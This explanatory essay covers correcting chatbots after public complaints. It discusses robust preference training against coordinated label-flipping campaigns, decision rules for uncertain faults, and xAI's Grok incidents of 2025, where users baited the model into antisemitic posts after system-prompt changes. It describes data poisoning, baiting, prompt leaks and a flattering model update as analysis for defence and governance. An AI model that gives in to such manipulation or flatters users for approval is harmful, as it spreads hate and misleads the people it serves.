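Instead of removing suspect ratings, a developer can change the training formula to allow for errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference has the same chance *ε* of being reversed, and that *ε* is below one half. If *L* is the loss for a pair as the rater labelled it, and *L′* is the loss with the labels swapped, their corrected loss is:

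*L̂ = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)*

The corrected loss, averaged over the random reversals, equals the loss the true labels would give. Suppose *ε* is 10%, and a pair's loss is 0.13 with the true label and 2.13 with the reversed one. If the rater's label is right, the corrected loss is (0.9 × 0.13 − 0.1 × 2.13)/0.8, or −0.12. If it is wrong, the corrected loss is (0.9 × 2.13 − 0.1 × 0.13)/0.8, or 2.38. The label is right 90% of the time, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 2.38, or 0.13, the same as the loss with the true label.

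The method works well when the errors are random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews and reversed 40% of the preferences at random. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean data. However, the correction requires about 1/(1 − 2*ε*)² times as much data, which is roughly 1.6 times as much when 10% of the labels are wrong and 25 times when 40% are.

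A campaign breaks the assumption that errors are spread evenly. Suppose Wren's developer has 100,000 preference pairs, and the forum has reversed all 1,000 that concern right of way. The error rate is 1% overall but 100% on right of way. With *ε* set to 1%, the corrected loss on those pairs is (0.99*L* − 0.01*L′*)/0.98, which still rewards the model for agreeing with the forum.

The correction even makes matters slightly worse. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it updates the model more strongly than ordinary DPO does on every pair, including pairs with reversed labels. They rely on correct labels outnumbering reversed ones, so that the model still moves in the right direction on average. But Wren has no correct labels on right of way.

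Estimating a separate error rate for each subject would help only if the developer had some trusted answers. The developer cannot tell from the ratings alone whether 10% or 90% of a subject's labels are wrong, as in Everitt and colleagues' mirror-image worlds. If exactly 50% are wrong, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a method for training on preference labels when an attacker may have reversed some of them. The method calculates how much reversing each pair's label could affect training, then removes the *K* pairs with the largest possible effect. These tend to be the pairs whose two answers differ most. The developer has to guess *K*, the maximum number of reversed labels, but does not have to know which labels were reversed.

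Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any *K* reversals can move the result for a simplified kind of model. The limit is loose if the remaining pairs give little information about some kind of answer, which is likely on a small subject that one group dominates. The method also discards honest pairs, including some of the most informative, and its tests on more complex models are still preliminary. The method could reduce the damage from a campaign, but it can't supply the honest ratings on right of way that Wren lacks.

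### The cost of discarding feedback

Because these defences have so many weaknesses, a developer might decide not to train on public feedback at all. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give some support for this in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They searched two large collections of real conversations for replies in which users praised an answer or said what was wrong with it. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Many users were pleased because the model had not refused an improper request, and some praised harmful answers to encourage more of them. Training a model to earn this praise could make it less safe even without an organized campaign.

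Training directly on the positive and negative feedback gave mixed results. On a test of difficult requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from one collection and to 24.3 with feedback from the other. A weaker model stayed at about −19 with the first collection and rose to 11.7 with the second. Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model write new answers that took the users' criticisms into account. Training on these answers helped with short questions, but on the difficult requests it was less effective than training on answers written without the criticisms.

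*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) argues that such tests underrate feedback. The researchers asked two models to revise faulty answers, with and without feedback. In one experiment they introduced the errors themselves, so they knew what a correct revision had to fix. In the other, they used 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

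| Test | Larger model, without and with feedback | Smaller model, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the researchers introduced | 86% and 96% fixed | 43% and 78% fixed |
| Complaints from real users | 70% and 89% fixed | 26% and 53% fixed |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. For real complaints, an automated judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Models were also worse at judging problems they couldn't fix without help. Liu and colleagues had also relied on automated judges, so they may have missed some of the benefit of feedback.

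The figures for real complaints are rough, because the automated check agreed only weakly with a human reviewer, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The check also measured whether the new answer did what the user wanted, so a model could pass by adopting a false correction. The experiment with known errors avoids this problem and is better evidence. Neither experiment involved training, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training.

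They also found that models corrected more errors when the feedback was more detailed. When the larger model was told only that something was wrong, it fixed about 3 percentage points more of the introduced errors than it did without feedback. When it was told exactly how to correct them, it fixed about 9 points more. The smaller model's gains were 10 and 32 points, respectively. A thumbs-down resembles the less detailed feedback, and it is also the easiest kind for a campaigner to produce.

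Developers can therefore be strict with bare ratings and still use written corrections. Someone from the religious community might explain that its funeral custom is legal and link to the relevant law. If Wren had learned the error from its training text, it could not have found it by itself, and an automated judge might make the same mistake. Staff can check the explanation once, write a correct answer and train Wren on that, whatever they decide about the hundreds of ratings that arrived with it.

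## Choosing a correction and testing it

Writing a correct answer and training Wren on it takes weeks, and people keep getting the wrong answer in the meantime. A developer can respond faster in other ways, but each has side effects.

| Response | Speed | What it reaches | Main side effect | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the post | Minutes | One post, but not the copies of it | Destroys evidence unless staff archive it first | A confirmed answer that does harm while it stays up |
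| Change what the chatbot reads | Hours or days | Every reply that would have used that source | Ordinary replies lose useful context | Planted context |
| Add a filter | Hours | The finished text of every reply | Blocks news and history that resemble the banned text | Dictated words, or plain requests as a stopgap |
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes | Every later reply | Can change answers on other subjects | Output nobody asked for, if a recent edit caused it |
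| Retrain the model | Weeks | Everything the model writes | Hard to predict and slow to reverse | Failures on plain requests |
| Suspend the chatbot | Minutes | Everyone who uses it | Ordinary users lose the service | Severe, widespread failures that staff can't yet explain |
| Do nothing yet | Immediate | Nothing | A genuine fault continues | Fabricated records and minor allegations that staff have not checked |

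If a screenshot was forged, the chatbot needs no change, though staff can publish the result of their log search. If users dictated the words, staff should stop the chatbot from repeating serious accusations on command. Blocking only that sentence achieves little, because users can dictate another. In the planted profile case, removing the profile text cut Wren's failures from 60% to 1%, so staff should change how Wren handles profiles, not its answers about drivers.

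When a chatbot produces bad output that nobody asked for, staff should check what they changed most recently and restore the previous version, even if they don't yet understand the cause. When it fails on a plain request, the cause is often the model itself, and a filter or prompt edit may reduce the harm until staff can retrain it.

### When to act on an uncertain fault

Staff often have to choose a response before they know whether the fault is genuine. A simple rule compares the two mistakes they could make. Here *p* is the probability that the fault is genuine, not the failure rate. *L₁* is the loss from ignoring a genuine fault, and *L₂* is the loss from a needless correction. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *p × L₁*, and acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L₂*, so staff should act if:

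*p > L₂ / (L₁ + L₂)*

If *L₁* is 50 and *L₂* is 5, the threshold is 5/55, or about 9%. If the losses are equal, it is 50%.

The threshold for acting depends on the correction as well as the fault. If a needless filter would do 2 units of harm and needless retraining 40, staff should add the filter when the fault is more than 4% likely to be genuine, but retrain only above 44%. They can therefore start with a small, reversible correction and wait for better evidence before changing the weights.

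The rule assumes that the correction prevents the whole loss. If a prompt edit would prevent only half of it, 25 replaces 50 in the formula and the threshold rises from 9% to about 17%.

Staff can also check whether the fault is genuine before they decide. If there is a 20% chance that it is, ignoring it has an expected loss of 10 units, and editing the prompt at once has an expected loss of 4. An afternoon of replays might settle whether the fault is genuine, and would add a loss of 1. If a genuine fault would do 10 units of harm that afternoon, checking first has an expected loss of 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 3, so staff should wait. If it would do 20 units of harm, the expected loss of checking first is 5, so they should edit the prompt while they check.

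These numbers are guesses, and someone who wants a particular decision can choose numbers that produce it. Staff should write the numbers down before they see the replays.

A more serious problem is that the rule leaves out how a correction affects later outcries. With a threshold of 9%, people making a false complaint need only convince staff that it has a one-in-ten chance of being true. If every outcry brings a change, baiting works, and the same people will do it again. Staff could include the harm from repeat campaigns in *L₂*. If one needless correction encouraged two more campaigns, each ending in another needless correction, *L₂* would be 15 and the threshold about 23%.

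A developer that never changed anything after an outcry would remove the incentive to bait, but real faults would persist and people would stop reporting them. It is better to base *p* on evidence that campaigners can't easily influence, such as neutral replays and random samples. Baiters who exposed a real fault would still cause a change, but perhaps not the one they wanted. For example, Wren's developer could stop it from wishing people dead, whatever character it is playing, and leave its answers on right of way as they were.

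### Grok's July 2025 posts

In mid-2025 xAI changed Grok several times after complaints that it was too "woke". In June, Grok said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. When a user objected, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, several studies support the claim that right-wing violence has been deadlier, so the correction was probably unnecessary. There is no sign that anyone organized the complaints, and the most influential one came from Musk, the company's owner.

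On 21 June Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok, meaning things that were politically incorrect but true. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found several falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. The request let anyone try to influence the model, but xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company used any of the replies.

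On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, xAI added system prompt instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday morning, users were complaining that Grok had shifted to the right. Fortune (2025) described a reply in which Grok said electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

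The antisemitic posts appeared that same Tuesday, 8 July. An account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in Texas floods "future fascists", and Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler. Lawmakers told Musk in the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

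Some users were plainly baiting Grok. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* describes neo-Nazi accounts goading it into recommending a second Holocaust. But observers quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* saw antisemitic comments in threads where nobody had clearly asked for them.

xAI began deleting posts and removed the "politically incorrect" instruction. It said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it, but did not explain how. Grok stopped replying in text and answered only with images, and later stopped posting images too. On Wednesday Musk blamed Grok for being too compliant and "too eager to please and be manipulated".

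By 12 July xAI had published its explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes. The company blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI attributed the mirroring to an outdated instruction accidentally included in the prompt, and said the underlying model was not at fault.

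Searches for Grok's surname had turned up the MechaHitler meme, so on 15 July xAI instructed Grok that outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences "cannot be trusted". Willison records that xAI later added "even when asked", presumably because users could get around the instruction by telling Grok to search. The change should stop reports of a bad answer from causing more bad answers, but it could also stop Grok from finding accurate reports of its failures when someone sincerely asks about them. By then xAI had also restored permission to make politically incorrect claims, this time asking for empirical evidence instead of anecdotes.

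### How well the evidence explains the posts

The public record shows what xAI changed in the published prompt, what Grok posted and how xAI responded, but the cause of the posts is less certain.

Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" instruction because xAI had added it two days before the posts. The timing is suggestive, and Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. But xAI blamed other lines and restored a similar instruction within about a week, so it evidently did not think the original was enough to cause the posts.

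xAI said it had found the three lines by ablation, which is the right method, but outsiders could not repeat the test properly. Willison noticed that the "tell it like it is" line did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI's explanation is therefore plausible but rests mainly on its own word.

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he accepted that baiting explained some of the posts but doubted that it explained them all. He spoke before xAI published its explanation and judged only the "politically incorrect" line, so his doubts count for less against the other three. His advice on prevention does not depend on the cause. He compared relying on a system prompt to attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape", and would instead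 have trained the model against hate speech, or at least run a detector on its output.

Musk's explanation and xAI's are compatible, since an instruction to mirror the thread would make provocation more effective. If both are right, the users' baiting does not excuse the posts, because xAI's instruction had made Grok easier to bait.

The New York Times tested how system prompts affected Grok's politics by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under the prompts xAI had used on different dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok would not say without "neutral statistics" whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

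According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. The changes were also erratic. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers significantly to the left, but this was reversed within days.

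The version of Grok that xAI offers businesses, which lacks these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. These comparisons are strong evidence that the prompt edits changed Grok's politics. We can learn less from them about the antisemitic posts, because survey questions don't show how Grok responds in a hostile thread.

Checking only the answer that drew the complaint would have missed most of these changes. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok once named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates". Judged by that answer alone, the correction worked, but this tests only one question.

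### Testing a correction

xAI had promised more careful checks two months before the July posts. After Grok's unprompted replies about "white genocide" in May, Platformer reported, xAI said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Review can catch a change that nobody authorized, but staff also need to test what an authorized change does.

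Suppose Wren's developer wants to stop it wishing people dead when users ask it to play an enraged character. Staff compare a filter that blocks words about death with a prompt edit that forbids threats and wishes of harm in any role it plays.

| Test | No correction | Word filter | Prompt edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 200 replays of the original request | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Failures on 1,000 new requests of the same kind | 90 | 70 | 12 |
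| Wrongly refused or blocked replies to 1,000 ordinary questions | 5 | 31 | 6 |
| Factual errors on 1,000 questions about traffic law | 30 | 30 | 32 |

The filter does best on the replay, which is the test a hurried developer is most likely to run. But users can still get Wren to wish people a fatal illness or a short life in words not on its list, and the filter blocks honest answers about road deaths. The prompt edit is better, although it still fails on about 1% of the new requests.

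The new requests should be ones the person who wrote the correction has not seen. Testers might ask for an enraged landlord or referee, use another language, or put the provocation in the thread instead of the request. After July 2025, for example, xAI believed that Grok had been mirroring hostile threads, so it would have needed to test Grok in such threads on many subjects.

Testing the chatbot on ordinary questions matters most when the correction targets baiting. According to The Decoder, xAI's revised instructions discourage Grok from replying directly to people who seem to be provoking or manipulating it. That could reduce bad posts, but many sincere users also argue with Grok, so staff should measure how often such an instruction makes it avoid answering fair challenges.

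The rise in errors on traffic law, from 30 to 32, could easily be chance. But with 1,000 questions for each version, staff could not rule out a real increase of nearly two percentage points. To measure the difference to within half a point, they would need about 9,000 questions for each version. They would need fewer if they asked both versions the same questions and compared the answers in pairs.

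The New York Times's method is easy to add to these tests. Before each release, staff can ask the old and new versions a fixed set of questions and read every answer that has changed. They will then find out before users do if an edit about role-play has also changed Wren's answers on cycling law.

Next, staff can release the correction to a small share of users. If Wren posts a million replies a month and a randomly chosen 1% of users get the new version, that version will post about 2,300 replies a week. A rise in wrongful refusals from 0.5% to 3% would mean about 70 refusals that week instead of 12. But a fault that appears in one reply in 10,000 would probably not appear that week. A small release also protects the public less on a social platform than in private chats, because one user in the test group can provoke a bad reply and show it to everyone.

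During this release, staff should compare blindly labelled samples of replies rather than rely on ratings, which favoured OpenAI's flattering update in April 2025. They should decide in advance what result would make them restore the old version.

Every temporary correction also needs a review date. When Drew Breunig read the 17,000-word system prompt of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, he found many "hotfixes", short instructions that seemed to address problems discovered after release. Each may have made sense when staff added it, but old instructions can conflict with new ones. If xAI's account is right, a leftover instruction contributed to the July posts. On the review date, staff can rerun the tests without the correction and remove it if it no longer helps.

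Staff should record the exact change, the reason for it and the test results, and publish as much of this as they safely can.

### Whether to publish prompts and incident reports

Publishing prompts lets outsiders find bad corrections. In February 2025, X users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to an xAI engineer quoted by Czopek, an employee had added it because "they thought it would help", and xAI removed it once users pointed it out. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts that May, so in July people could see both the "politically incorrect" instruction and its removal.

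The argument against publication is that it also helps baiters. If they read that a chatbot must match the tone of the thread, they know to build a hostile thread first. A published list of forbidden words shows them which words to avoid.

But keeping a prompt secret gives only limited protection. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report from May 2025, notes that people used prompt injection to expose Microsoft's hidden instructions to its Bing chatbot. Baiters can also find a weakness by trial and error, as the Twitter user who discovered Tay's "repeat after me" command did. Secrecy is more useful for the details of a filter, because baiters lose time on each failed guess.

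Public prompts are also useful only if they are complete. Willison recommended that xAI update its public collection automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, because the manual process was inadequate. Even with a complete prompt, outsiders would not know how xAI had trained the model.

A useful incident report gives the failure rate before and after the correction, describes the tests that identified the cause, and lists the allegations that staff rejected. Developers can leave out the exact wording of an attack until the correction has passed its tests. Reports give baiters publicity, but they can also show that a campaign failed. If Wren's developer reported that it had checked 280 complaints about cycling law, found no error and changed nothing, the motorists' forum would have less reason to try again.

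### Official responsibility for baited outputs

Regulators have mostly looked at what companies did to prevent a harmful post, even when users tried to provoke it. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate (Euronews, 2025, *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments*). The Commission then called in xAI representatives (Kolodny, 2025, *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*). In November, a Commission spokesperson said X had an "obligation to take action against risks relating to Grok" (Foo, 2025, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*).

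Government pressure to correct a chatbot can also serve other purposes. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content in July 2025, after authorities said it had insulted President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values. A developer should check such a complaint like any other, although it may have to obey a court order whatever it finds.

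The British government took a position similar to the Commission's in March 2026, after users had asked Grok for vulgar posts about football disasters. Its statement, which MyJoyOnline published in full, called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". The government said that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content, and that these services must keep out illegal material, such as hateful or abusive posts. The statement made no exception for content that users had deliberately requested.

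In its defence, Grok replied that users had prompted it. It also replied, according to Elliott in *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, that the Hillsborough post was not hate speech under UK law because football fans are not a protected group. A chatbot's legal opinion carries little weight, but offensive content is not necessarily illegal. The government did not say in its statement which posts, if any, broke the law. Elliott reported that many of the posts had been deleted but that nobody had announced any change to Grok's safeguards against such requests.

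Posting in public can itself bring a chatbot's output under the UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces the Act, explained in February that it generally does not cover images a chatbot makes in a one-to-one conversation, unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over sexualized images that the Grok account had posted, but not xAI over the creation of illegal images in its standalone app.

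That investigation was still open on 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet said whether X broke the law. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the decision rule, a possible fine raises a developer's loss from ignoring a genuine fault.

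EU law addresses manipulation more directly. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover how "intentional manipulation of their service", including through inauthentic use, affects the risks, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Article 34*. A platform that blames manipulation for a harmful post should therefore have considered such manipulation in advance.

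In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had met these duties when it added Grok's features. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names sexualized images as one of the risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. On 3 December the Commission had still not decided the case.

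These duties fall on the platform, which may not be the chatbot's developer. If the same law had applied to Tay in 2016, Twitter would have had to assess the risks, although only Microsoft could retrain the chatbot.

Users can be held responsible even if the company is too. Since 6 February 2026, British law has made it an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a claim at the High Court in London by the Labour MP Jess Asato, which tests whether xAI is liable for sexualized images its users generate. In July, Asato asked the court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If the court granted the order, xAI could no longer treat the safeguards as a temporary correction to remove when the complaints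 stopped.
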